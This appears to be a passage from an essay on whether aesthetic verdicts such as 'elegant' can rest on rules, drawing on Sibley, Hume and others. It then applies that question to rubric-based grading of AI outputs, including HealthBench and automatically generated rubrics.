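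That leaves positive words such as "elegant" and "beautiful", for which Kulka defends Sibley with two arguments. The first is that if these words had sufficient conditions, someone could write a best-selling manual for producing masterpieces, but nobody has. This shows at most that nobody has found conditions short enough for an artist to follow, and longer ones might exist. His better argument is that any description that leaves some details open describes a style at best, and every style has bad works as well as good ones.

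Because of this asymmetry, a grading rubric could include checks that reliably catch bad explanations, such as whether an answer says the same thing five times, and an answer could still pass all of them without being elegant.

### Walton's categories

Even a check for repetition depends on the kind of text. In a villanelle, a poem of nineteen lines, two lines each appear four times, and many villanelles are elegant.

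Kendall Walton gave a general account of such differences in "Categories of Art" (1970). He called a feature standard for a category if it helps to place a work in that category, as flatness does for paintings. A feature is variable if works in the category can differ in it, and contra-standard if it tends to exclude a work from the category. Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes reliefs called guernicas, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that bulge and jut in different ways. People there would see the flatness of Picasso's painting as a variable feature. The painting might strike them as cold or dull compared with other guernicas, whereas viewers used to paintings find it violent.

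Walton's example supports step 3 if the list contains only features of the object itself, because the same object can have different aesthetic qualities in different categories. It also suggests that adding the category to the list could fix the problem. If the list specifies that an answer is an explanation for a reader without a science background, a missing technical term might count only in the answer's favour.

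I doubt this gives a sufficient condition, because Kulka's point about styles applies to explanations too. He compares two Picasso aquatints of bulls from 1959 that have the same size, style and technique. Each has different figures to balance, so what balanced one would not necessarily have balanced the other. Finding the right category can also require an evaluation. Walton considered the maker's intention and the categories of the maker's society, but also which category makes the work seem best. This is less of a problem for AI outputs, because users usually say what kind of text they want.

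### A complete table of verdicts

If a writer chooses each word of a 150-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000 to the power 150, or 10 to the power 600, possible texts, most of them gibberish. Given dependence, once the request and the reader are fixed, so is whether each text is elegant, not elegant or borderline. In principle, a table could list every text with its status. An answer would then be elegant if and only if it was identical to one of the texts marked "elegant", and identity of wording is a non-evaluative feature.

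Sibley wrote that people could describe a thing in non-aesthetic terms "as fully as we please" without anyone having to admit that it was graceful. Zemach objected that a musical score is a mostly non-aesthetic description from which a listener can learn a good deal about a piece's aesthetic character. Kulka adapted the objection to a poem by William Blake. A description that gives the first word as "The", the second as "modest" and so on through the last word contains the whole poem, so it must be possible to judge the poem from it. Kulka conceded that Sibley's sentence is wrong.

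Kulka replies that a full description fits only one work. "Everything with exactly these words is elegant" is therefore a verdict on a single text, not a general rule. The complete table is a collection of 10 to the power 600 such verdicts, far too many to write down. Someone would have to judge each text before filling in its row, so the table records verdicts without giving grounds for them.

Perhaps the rows could be combined into shorter descriptions. Zemach thought that a nearly full description would make a verdict nearly certain. Kulka replies that an artist could ruin the *Mona Lisa*'s expression by twisting her mouth and making her cross-eyed, while leaving over 99 percent of the picture unchanged. Similarly, a description that fixes all but one word of the elegant ice answer fits 10,000 texts, most of which make no sense at that word.

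Still, the line between full and partial descriptions is less sharp than Kulka makes it. If the elegant answer says the bottle "splits", it would be just as elegant with "cracks". A description that left only this choice open would be partial but would still guarantee elegance. So some sufficient conditions cover more than one text. But somebody with taste had to judge this choice harmless, and nobody can infer from that judgement which choices are harmless in a different answer.

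### A trained scorer

Suppose a developer trains a neural network on thousands of readers' verdicts to score texts for elegance from 0 to 1. The network consists of perhaps billions of numbers and a procedure for multiplying and adding them. Unlike the table, it would fit on a computer, and it would score texts that nobody had judged. If it scored all the elegant texts above 0.5, and no others, "scores above 0.5 on this network" would be a non-evaluative condition that entailed elegance. Sibley's conclusion would then be false if it covered every possible condition.

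The developer could not establish this, because any test covers only a sample of the texts. Sibley described a man in a similar position, who lacks taste and works out rules for applying "delicate" by observation and induction. The man is often right, but a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations. In Sibley's view, he has guessed that the object is delicate without seeing that it is. Zemach compared him to a colour-blind physicist, who can't see red but can identify red objects by measuring wavelengths. Kulka objects that the physicist relies on a lawful connection between wavelength and colour, and that nobody has shown a similar connection for delicacy.

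The physics of colour is more complicated than either of them allows. Very different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same shade of red because they affect the human eye in the same way. To identify every red object, the physicist would need a model of the eye. A network trained on readers' verdicts may likewise be a model of those readers. The texts it scored highly would then be alike in that such readers would call them elegant. The network could be an excellent way to find elegant texts, but it would not give the readers a feature to point to when someone asked why a text was elegant.

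Suppose Ruth defends the answer about the bottle by telling Tom that it scored 0.83. Tom learns that many readers would probably like the answer, but he can't find the 0.83 in it the way he can find the return of the bottle in its last sentence. To use a condition as a reason, a person has to be able to tell whether the answer meets it and understand what it has to do with elegance. However often the score is right, it doesn't give people such a reason, and neither does the word count that happened to match a grader's verdicts on all 200 ice answers.

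Sibley's argument is most convincing about conditions that people could use in this way. He also denied that the trouble was simply extreme complexity, but his examples do not rule that out. A function too complicated for anybody to follow might still pick out the elegant texts.

### What survives for the four claims

Sibley's argument assumes that aesthetic qualities such as elegance depend on a work's other features, so it is not evidence against that dependence. Zemach thought it contradictory to say that a quality depends on other features but that no rule connects them. Kulka replies with the example of paintings by Bellini, Jawlensky and Braque, which are all well balanced. Each painting's balance depends on its own shapes and colours, but that doesn't give us a formula for balance.

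Features can also predict a verdict without entailing it. Kulka takes Sibley to mean that non-aesthetic information might not even raise the probability of a correct verdict. Sibley is inconsistent about this. He wrote that the man without taste might as easily have been wrong as right, but also that such a man could be right frequently, which is enough for prediction.

Features can sometimes conclusively justify a verdict against an answer, but they can only support a verdict in its favour. Sibley noticed that critics often give this support by imagining a change, such as a lighter yellow in one part of a painting, and asking how flat the result would have been. Kulka, who wrote his sceptical paper as a devil's advocate, bases his own theory on the similar idea that we see a work's merits by comparing it with worse alternatives and its faults by comparing it with better ones. Ruth could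 replace the last sentence of the elegant answer with "That is why ice floats" and ask Tom to read both versions. If he notices the loss, she has given him a reason without claiming that every answer should end with a bottle. She may still be committed to some general rule, and Sibley himself later accepted general criteria of merit.

Replacing the word with a list of features works least well for "elegant", because a list that people can use may rule out some essays but probably cannot guarantee that the rest are elegant. The argument does not extend directly to "good", because Sibley treated the step from qualities such as balance to a verdict of merit as a separate question. Monroe Beardsley's rule for that step was that unity, intensity and complexity make a work aesthetically excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgment objects that there are still no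 laws about what makes a work intense. A rubric with items for clarity, organization and vividness likewise lacks laws about what gives an answer each of these qualities. But a good answer to the ice request also has to get the physics right and stay near 150 words, and graders can check both without taste.

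## Whether a reason for a verdict must be a general rule

Rules about brevity have exceptions. The 29-word version of the ice answer was curt, and a nine-word letter of condolence would be worse for being so short. Yet if Ruth calls the answer about the bottle elegant because it wastes no words, it seems that wasting no words should count in favour of every other text too. Otherwise, Tom could fairly ask why it counts here.

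Ruth could reply that she said "wastes", and that words which comfort a widow are not wasted. Her rule then has no exceptions, but only because "wastes", like "rambling", already includes a criticism. People easily agree to such rules. Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everyone applauds elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics find they meant different things by these words when they discuss particular works.

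So Ruth's rule either has exceptions or needs an evaluation before anyone can apply it. Generalists still think a critic's reasons must be general. Particularists think a reason can support a verdict on one work without committing the critic to anything about others.

### Isenberg's directions for looking

The philosopher Arnold Isenberg defended particularism in "Critical Communication" (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the concept of the aesthetic sets out the argument that he thought a critic would have to be making if reasons were premises:

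1. Artworks that have feature p are better for having it.
2. This work has p.
3. So this work is better for having p.

A critic might praise a painting for the wavelike contour of the figures in its foreground. Nobody believes that every painting with such a contour is better for it, and Isenberg thought the same was true of every purely descriptive feature. He concluded that the critic is giving "directions for perceiving" rather than arguing from a general rule. Mentioning the contour narrows the ways a viewer might look at the painting, so that the viewer groups the figures together and sees what the critic saw.

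On this account, Ruth's remark succeeds if Tom rereads the answer, notices how each sentence prepares for the next, and finds it elegant. It can succeed even if wasting no words doesn't make other texts better. But if Tom had only a list of the answer's features, he would have no grounds for a verdict, because the list is only a guide to what to notice in the answer.

But many things can change how a person sees a text without being reasons. Ruth might get Tom to like the answer by telling him, falsely, that a poet he admires wrote it. According to *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons* (Jovanović, 2015), Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar call Isenberg's view "illusionism" because it implies that the critic's apparent reasons are not really statements in support of the verdict. Blanshard had made much the same complaint about emotivism.

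James Shelley holds, and Jovanović agrees, that a critic's reasons explain what a work's value consists in. The return of the bottle is part of what makes the answer elegant, while the story about the poet is not, even if both would win Tom over. Shelley thinks such reasons are general in a sense, although critics do not use general rules to reach their verdicts. This seems right about what Ruth is doing, but Tom can still ask why economy makes this answer elegant and another one curt. Ruth will probably have to compare the two.

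Isenberg also held that a word such as "assonance" means different things to different critics. Jovanović rejects this because it doesn't fit the way people use such words. Isenberg's view would be even more of a problem for a rubric, because the rubric's author needs "defines every technical term" to mean the same thing to each grader.

### Better premises

Beardsley thought that premise 1 was true of three very general features, unity, complexity and intensity, which he named as grounds of aesthetic excellence. He called them "safe", meaning that an increase in any one of them always improves a work, provided that neither of the others decreases. He called all other features "risky". Economy is risky, so Ruth's reason is incomplete until she adds that economy makes this answer more unified or more intense. The curt version is not a counterexample, because its economy may have done neither.

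Sibley objected that the features of a work interact, so even unity can make a work worse. An editor could unify the plodding ice answer further by starting every sentence with "Water", and it would get worse. Beardsley's proviso lets him reply that the change might also have made the answer less complex. But testing that reply requires measuring complexity without first deciding that the answer got worse. Otherwise the proviso can explain away any counterexample. Even if the rule is true, someone has to judge whether an answer has these qualities before the rule can support a verdict.

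Stephen Davies and John Bender looked for less ambitious premises. Davies limited each rule to a type of work, such as romantic symphonies or Hollywood Westerns. For the ice answers, such a rule might be that explanations for readers without a science background are better when they avoid undefined terms. This restriction removes many counterexamples, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, Davies gives no good reason to think it removes all of them.

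Bender proposed rules about tendencies, for example that concision tends to make explanations better. A single counterexample cannot refute a tendency. However, critics don't usually speak in probabilities. Someone who calls a film "almost certainly good" sounds as if they haven't seen it. This is a fair objection to Bender's account of criticism, but it would not matter to a developer who only wants to predict which of a thousand answers are good.

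All of these proposals must explain how a critic learns the rule. Nobody has derived a convincing list of good-making features from the nature of art, so the critic presumably has to find good works and notice what they have in common, which means recognising good works without the rule. The encyclopedia entry adds that a rule based on observations can be no sounder than those observations, but this is too hasty. If twenty careful readers each judge a hundred explanations, a rule that fits most of their 2,000 verdicts may well be more reliable than one tired reader's verdict on the next explanation, though the twenty readers still had to judge without the rule.

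### Sibley's defaults

In a later paper, "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics", Sibley started from the observation that "it is good because it is comical" makes sense by itself, while "it is good because it is yellow" and "it is good because it lasts twelve minutes" make sense only if the speaker says more. He concluded that qualities such as grace, balance and comicality are inherently positive. They count in a work's favour by default, though not in every work, since a comic touch can spoil a tragedy.

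Conolly and Haydar describe this default by what a critic has to explain. A critic who calls a melody wonderful because it is slow must give a linking explanation, since slowness is neither good nor bad in itself. A critic who faults a work for a quality that normally counts in its favour must give a reversing explanation. Jovanović's example is a critic who thinks bizarrely tragic elements mar *The Merchant of Venice*.

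The ice answers provide examples of both kinds. "It has 150 words" needs a link, which the request supplies, while "It wastes no words" needs none. If Tom marks the answer down for wasting no words, he has to say what reverses the default, perhaps that somebody will read it aloud to children who need time to keep up. A list of merits therefore gives him a presumption in the answer's favour, but he would have to read the answer to find out whether anything in it reverses one of those merits.

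If economy can make a text worse, it isn't obvious what remains of the claim that economy is inherently good. George Dickie suggested that a work whose only merit was economy would be good to that extent, but Jovanović doubts that such works exist. It is more plausible to treat the default as a rule about who owes an explanation, which can hold even if the explanation is often available. Jovanović thinks this, too, gives Sibley's merits more independence than they have, because a listener can always ask for more explanation. On her own account, a speaker who calls a text economical merely suggests that it is better for being so, and can cancel the suggestion without contradiction by saying "It's economical, and that's what is wrong with it." She thinks the suggestion may have arisen because qualities like economy have so often appeared in good works.

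Sibley's default does not bring back mechanical grading on any of these readings, because he thought people must use taste again to see whether a work's balance helps it.

### Holism about reasons

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further in *Ethics without Principles* (2004). According to his holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour in one case may count against in another, or not count at all. In one of his examples, something looks red to a person, which is normally a reason for them to believe that it is red. But if they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue.

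A generalist can reply that the full reason was always "it looks red to someone who has not taken such a drug", and that this always supports the same conclusion. Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. Ruth's reason for calling the answer elegant is its economy. That reason may depend on nobody reading the answer aloud to small children, but this condition is not part of it. Dancy's distinction seems right, but it makes little practical difference to the author of a rubric, who has to anticipate such conditions either way.

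Jovanović reports Margaret Little's objection that holism flattens the moral landscape. If any feature can count in any direction, it is hard to see what distinguishes cruelty from the colour of somebody's shoes. There would likewise be no more reason to put "wastes no words" in a rubric than "contains eleven commas". Dancy can reply that some features are reasons by default, unless something prevents them from being reasons. That brings his view close to Sibley's, and Anna Bergqvist has argued that Sibley was himself a particularist. Jovanović disagrees, because Sibley explicitly denied that every reason for praising one work could be a reason for faulting another.

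If Dancy is right, a list of an answer's features does not support a verdict by itself. The person reading the list also has to know enough about the rest of the answer and the request to tell whether each feature counts for or against the answer.

### Verdicts on unread answers

Richard Wollheim thought that no list of features could be enough to ground a judgement of aesthetic value. In 1980 he stated what he called the acquaintance principle, that such judgements "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He added that people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits. First-hand experience of a written answer means reading it, and any accurate copy will do. Philosophers disagree about whether a good photograph of a painting is enough.

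Kant held this idea before it had a name. He wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem will not make a man find it beautiful, and he thought a proof from rules was an even weaker basis for the judgement. If critics' rules proved that a poem was beautiful but it did not please him, Kant said, he would stop his ears. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anybody should read film critics if nothing they say can justify one's own judgement of the film. Isenberg's account suggests an answer, which is that a critic can help people see more in the film when they watch it.

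Others think people can learn about aesthetic qualities from someone else. According to *Acquaintance Principle*, Malcolm Budd argued that a person has to experience a work to appreciate its gracefulness, but can know from a reliable informant that it is graceful. Robert Hopkins gives an argument from track records in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011). Suppose a friend has recommended 50 essays to Ruth as elegant, and she agreed about 46 of them after reading them. If the friend now calls another essay elegant, Ruth has good inductive evidence that it is. One might object that people disagree too much about taste for anyone to count as reliable. Hopkins answers that if disagreement makes Ruth's friend unreliable, it makes Ruth unreliable too.

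Hopkins still thinks there may be something wrong with adopting the friend's verdict. He compares this to the case of an expert who believes a colleague is the better philosopher but works through the colleague's argument before accepting the conclusion. The expert could gain knowledge from the colleague's word but declines to. Similarly, a person might have to grasp the grounds for an aesthetic verdict to have a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) notes that this idea also assumes that nobody can grasp those grounds without engaging with the work or a good substitute. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) defends the acquaintance principle against supposed counterexamples from conceptual art, and Tooming (2026) describes the principle's interpretation as highly contentious.

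A developer might receive scorecards for a thousand answers and read none of the answers. If the only entry on a scorecard is "elegant", the developer has only the grader's testimony. If the scorecard lists features and the developer concludes from them that the answer is elegant, the developer is relying on inference, which Wollheim's principle also excludes. On Budd's view, the developer can know that the answer is elegant if such scorecards have proved reliable, including those from an AI grader with a good enough record. On Hopkins's view, the developer might be able to get this knowledge from the scorecard without having the right to hold the belief as their own. They could still publish the answer and say that the graders found it elegant.

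Unlike the word "elegant" alone, the features on the scorecard suggest where to look if the developer decides to read the answer. The acquaintance principle covers only judgements of aesthetic value, so a person can be entitled to believe that the ice answer has 150 words without counting them personally.

### Hume's judges and the key in the barrel

Some people's judgements deserve more trust than others'. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, holds that Miss Beevor, a character in a novel by Rebecca West, may accept a conclusion simply because someone better qualified to judge says so. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of well-qualified people, whom he calls true judges. A true judge has good sense and a delicate taste, has practised on works of the relevant sort and compared many of them, and is free from prejudice.

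Rules have a smaller part in this account. Hume thought they were general observations about what has pleased people in different countries and ages. The poet Ariosto broke several of them with his improbable stories and constant interruptions but still pleased his readers, which Hume attributed to other merits, such as the clarity and force of his expression. If the interruptions themselves had pleased readers, Hume would have concluded that they were not faults and that the rule against them was wrong.

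Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key shows that both kinsmen were right to have reservations, even though their reports seemed to conflict, because each had tasted something that was really there. It does not prove that the wine was good. Neither man needed a rule to reach his verdict. Hume says their palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the barrel, but they would have found it harder to convince the people who laughed.

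Hume thought general rules serve the same purpose for writing as the key did for the wine. Suppose Ruth finds one draft of the ice answer faintly confusing, and Tom notices nothing wrong. She rereads it and sees that "it" in the fourth sentence could mean either the bottle or the water. She shows Tom another text in which the same ambiguity is much worse, and he stumbles over it himself. He now has reason to think he missed a fault in the draft. People who can judge without rules might therefore still want them, because they can learn a rule from clear cases and use it where a fault is slight or hidden among other things.

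The kinsmen named leather and iron before anyone had looked in the barrel, whereas Ruth went looking for a fault after she had found the draft confusing. A determined reader can find some fault in almost any draft, so the ambiguous "it" may not be what confused her. A feature found later supports a grader's verdict much better if the grader has already said roughly what it will be. It also helps if someone else knows where the fault is, as when researchers deliberately weaken literary passages to see whether graders notice.

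Hume saw that his account raised the question of how to recognise a true judge. If people can do this only by checking whether someone admires good works, they must already know which works are good. He replied that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This works well for some of the qualities, since a manager can find out how many explanations a grader has read and can hide the authors' names. It works less well for delicacy, because Hume thought its best test was a person's response to models and principles that had long won general approval. So he needs some agreed verdicts to start from. That isn't viciously circular as long as the agreed cases are different from the disputed ones, as they are when a manager tests new graders on old answers.

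Even true judges may disagree without either being at fault. Hume suggested that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He also noticed that some people love conciseness while others prefer a rich and copious style, and he thought no standard could settle such preferences. Ruth's praise for wasting no words could reflect a preference of this kind. However, Hume also expected critics to judge a work from the position of its intended audience. The user who asked about ice set a limit of about 150 words, so a grader who wanted a more copious answer would be substituting their own preference for the user's.

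### A criterion as premise, default or pointer

Suppose a teacher asks for an explanation of why ice floats, which she will read aloud to a class of seven-year-olds. One answer states three times, in slightly different words, that water takes up more room when it freezes. The rubric contains the check "States each fact only once".

If the check is a premise, the answer fails it and is therefore worse, and the grader has nothing further to consider. Davies could say that the rule holds for explanations read silently, so the rubric's author has applied it to the wrong type of text. Beardsley would ask whether the repetition makes the answer less unified, complex or intense. Either way, someone has to correct the rule before the grader can reach a different result.

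If the check states a default, repetition counts against the answer unless the grader can explain why it helps here. That is easy to explain, since children who are listening can't look back at a sentence they missed. The rubric then needs a space for exceptions and the grader's reasons for them. Another person can check whether those reasons are good, but the score no longer depends only on the check's yes-or-no result.

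If the check is a pointer, it is worth no marks. The grader uses it to find the three sentences, then judges whether they make the answer better or worse. Two graders could agree that the answer repeats itself and still reach opposite verdicts without either misapplying the rubric.

In Hume's account, however, the check is only as good as the experience behind it. If experienced teachers who have read many such explanations to children keep preferring the ones that repeat the main point, the check's author should conclude that repetition is not a fault in this kind of answer, and rewrite the check.

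## How a rubric breaks a verdict into checks

The check "States each fact only once" failed because its author had not thought of children who would be listening. Many rubrics for AI outputs reduce the risk of overlooking a case like this by covering a single request. A rubric for a reader in a hurry can penalize repetition, and the rubric for the teacher's request can leave that check out. Each check then has to hold only for answers to one request, not for explanations in general.

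### From essay marks to yes-or-no questions

A teacher who marks essays holistically gives each one a single grade. With an analytic rubric, the teacher gives separate marks for qualities such as organization and vocabulary. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a finer type, the atomic rubric, in which each item is a minimal statement that the grader marks as true or false of the output rather than rating by degree.

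Ruth and Tom used an analytic rubric to score the ice answers for directness, ease of following and memorability. They happened to agree, but other graders could easily differ over whether the plodding answer deserves a 6 or a 7 for ease of following. An atomic item such as "Defines density if it uses the word" leaves less room for disagreement. It also records less detail, since a clear definition and a barely adequate one both get a yes.

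Within about two years, developers of AI graders moved from scoring whole responses to checking them against specific requirements. In MT-Bench (2023), the grader scores a whole response from 1 to 10. In G-Eval (2023), a language model scores several dimensions of quality on graded scales. InfoBench (2024) lists requirements for each instruction and scores a response by the share it meets.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes two methods in which a language model writes the questions. In TICK (2024), the model writes them directly from the request. In CheckEval (2025), it turns a dimension that experts have defined, such as fluency, into specific questions. Zhou and Tan tried TICK with newer models on 100 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, each with one preferred and one rejected response. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15.

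### The procedure

The author of an atomic rubric starts by collecting requirements. The ice request specifies the task, the length and the intended reader. It doesn't specify that the physics must be right, because people usually take that for granted. An expert can add such unstated requirements, and so can an author with a good reference answer. Zhou and Tan list other sources of requirements, including reviewers' comments, people thinking aloud while they grade, and contrasts between better and worse responses.

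Next, the author splits the requirements until each states one thing. "Explains correctly and simply why ice floats" combines two, so a grader could not answer yes or no about an explanation that is correct but hard to follow. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, also requires that a grader can apply each criterion without seeing the reference answer. It accepts "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" but not "Calculates the length of side AB", which would leave the grader to work out the length.

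The author then removes overlapping items. If a rubric contains both "Leaves no technical term unexplained" and "Uses only words the reader knows", an answer that mentions hydrogen bonds without explaining them loses points twice for one fault. In Zhou and Tan's software, a program finds items with similar meanings and a language model merges them.

The author then gives each item points according to its importance, with negative points for faults. Some authors instead count every item equally, which is also a choice of weights.

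The grader, usually a language model, now answers each check. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a check as a function g(P, R) that returns 1 if the response R satisfies the criterion for the request P, and 0 otherwise. A grader can answer all the checks at once, which takes less compute, or one at a time, so that its answer to one check cannot influence its answer to the next.

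Finally, a program multiplies each answer by its points and adds up the results. For m checks with answers g₁ to gₘ and points w₁ to wₘ, the total is w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ, which the program usually divides by the largest total possible. There are other ways to combine the answers besides a weighted sum.

### A rubric for the ice request

Here is a small rubric for the ice request, with the results for the plodding answer, the elegant answer and a new, flawed one. The flawed answer has 140 words and gives the correct cause. However, it mentions hydrogen bonds without saying what they are, and it adds that water is the only substance that expands when it freezes. (Bismuth and gallium do too.)

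| Check | Points | Plodding | Elegant | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct cause | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves no technical term unexplained | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps to 150 words | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a false statement | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 12/12 = 1 | 12/12 = 1 | (5 + 3 − 4)/12 = 0.33 |

The denominator is 12 because the positive points add up to 12, the most an answer can earn. An answer that met none of the first three criteria and contained a false statement would score −4/12, or −0.33.

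The wording needs more work before a grader can rely on it. "States the correct cause" is not self-contained by the standard of Patel and colleagues. A better version is "States that ice is lighter than an equal volume of water because water expands when it freezes". That sentence makes two claims, so a strict rubric writer would split it again, perhaps giving 3 points for the expansion and 2 for the lightness. "Keeps to 150 words" is also unclear, because the user asked for *about* 150 and might accept 153.

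The plodding and elegant answers both score 1. The curt 29-word answer also scores 1 if "keeps to" sets only a maximum. On that reading, the rubric gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

Shen and colleagues use only positive weights, because any negative check can be rewritten as a positive one. "Contains a false statement" would become "Contains no false statement", worth 4 points, and the flawed answer would score 8/16, or 0.5. Every answer gains 4 points from this change, so the ranking of answers to this request stays the same.

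The change can still affect a comparison of models over several requests, because a false statement now lowers the score by a quarter of the full score instead of a third. Suppose model A gives the flawed answer and model B gives the same answer without the false statement. On another request, with ten equally weighted checks, A passes three more than B. B has the higher average with the negative check, but replacing it with the positive one puts A ahead.

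### HealthBench

OpenAI used this kind of rubric in HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a model writes the next reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that they contributed over 11 months. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

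Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never 0. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it says that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends doubling the dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI-written summaries. About 30 percent of the criteria described content to avoid. Most criteria belonged to a single conversation, but about 15 percent were "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations.

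The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and instruction following, which allows a more specific diagnosis than one overall grade. For example, Google's summaries earned 54 percent of the available points for accuracy but 22 percent for completeness, so they left things out more often than they got things wrong.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring method in symbols. For conversation i, let wᵢⱼ be the points for criterion j, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

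sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢⱼ / Σⱼ max(wᵢⱼ, 0),

which is the formula used for the ice answers. The overall score is the mean over all conversations, so a conversation with forty criteria counts no more than one with five.

A single response can have a negative score, because Shen and colleagues explain that the benchmark limits only the final mean to the range from 0 to 100 percent. Harmful advice in one conversation can therefore cancel credit from another. For example, if one response scores −0.33 and another scores 1, their mean is about 0.33, but it would be 0.5 if the negative score were first replaced with 0.

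GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. OpenAI tested it against physicians on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" answers that matched the physicians' and the share of the physicians' "met" answers that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for "not met".

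Simple agreement would be misleading here because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77 percent of the physicians' judgements. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 for agreement with one another. On these criteria, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. This is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases and most cases had only two graders. The test also covered only 34 criteria and provides no evidence about criteria written for a single conversation. Those may be easier to apply, because the one about antibiotics, for example, leaves little to interpret.

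A grader can also correctly apply a criterion that is wrong. *MDIA* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, whose 525 tasks come from a pool of 15,079 conversations with clinicians. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compares the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines. After excluding 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found that the guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89 percent. It lowered this to 86 percent to allow for mistakes by the language model that did much of the matching. Another 28 criteria contradicted the guidelines, so a response that followed the guidelines could lose points on them.

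A long response has more chances than a short one to meet a positive criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts for this. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the adjustment changes each score before the scores are averaged.

### What experts score on experts' rubrics

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. They chose 30 because most cases in a pilot had needed between 28 and 32. They asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34 percent. Physicians' answers scored somewhat higher on HealthBench Professional, at 0.437 according to *MDIA*.

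The low scores probably don't mean that most of these physicians gave bad answers. A rubric that includes everything a careful expert might mention can describe a longer answer than any expert would write. Zheng and colleagues had also removed cases on which AI responses scored above 50 percent, which probably lowered the physicians' scores. A developer needs to know what competent people score on a rubric before calling 40 percent a poor result. Google's summaries earned 38 percent of the available points on HealthBench, but that figure alone doesn't show how they compare with a doctor's reply.

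Equal weights cause a different problem, because missing a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score as much as omitting a minor courtesy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Patel and colleagues wrote rubrics for 528 of their 820 problems, with a median of six criteria each. They tested the drafts with several language models and rewrote criteria on which the models repeatedly reported low confidence. Each criterion is worded to check a single thing, but a grader can give partial credit between 0 and 1. Each problem took about 11 hours of work, including writing the problem, its answer and any rubric.

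### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Experts can't spend hours on every request a chatbot receives, so researchers also have language models write rubrics. These rubrics can make judgements less accurate. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose the better of two responses. It chose correctly in 55.6 percent of pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9 percent with a rubric it had written from the request alone. Ties may explain part of the drop, because their method counts a response as the winner only if its total score is higher.

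Recursive Rubric Decomposition first has a language model draft criteria from the request and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too coarse and has the model split it. For the ice request, nearly every response would state the correct cause, so the model might then add "Explains why part of the ice stays above the surface", which fewer responses would satisfy.

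The method then discards criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o, as well as criteria that largely repeat others. It continues splitting and filtering until it has rejected about 15 proposals. In one test, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Both steps can introduce mistakes. Shen and colleagues warn that the filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, which the stronger model may not provide, and that too much splitting can produce criteria about quirks of the samples. If only one of the eight ice answers mentioned a bottle, "Mentions a bottle" would separate it from the rest, even though a good answer doesn't need to mention one.

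The weights in this method depend on how far the checks duplicate one another. Suppose there are m equally weighted checks. Let μ measure how strongly each one tends to favour the better response, let σ² be the variance of its errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two checks. Shen and colleagues show that the probability of choosing the wrong response is then at most

exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

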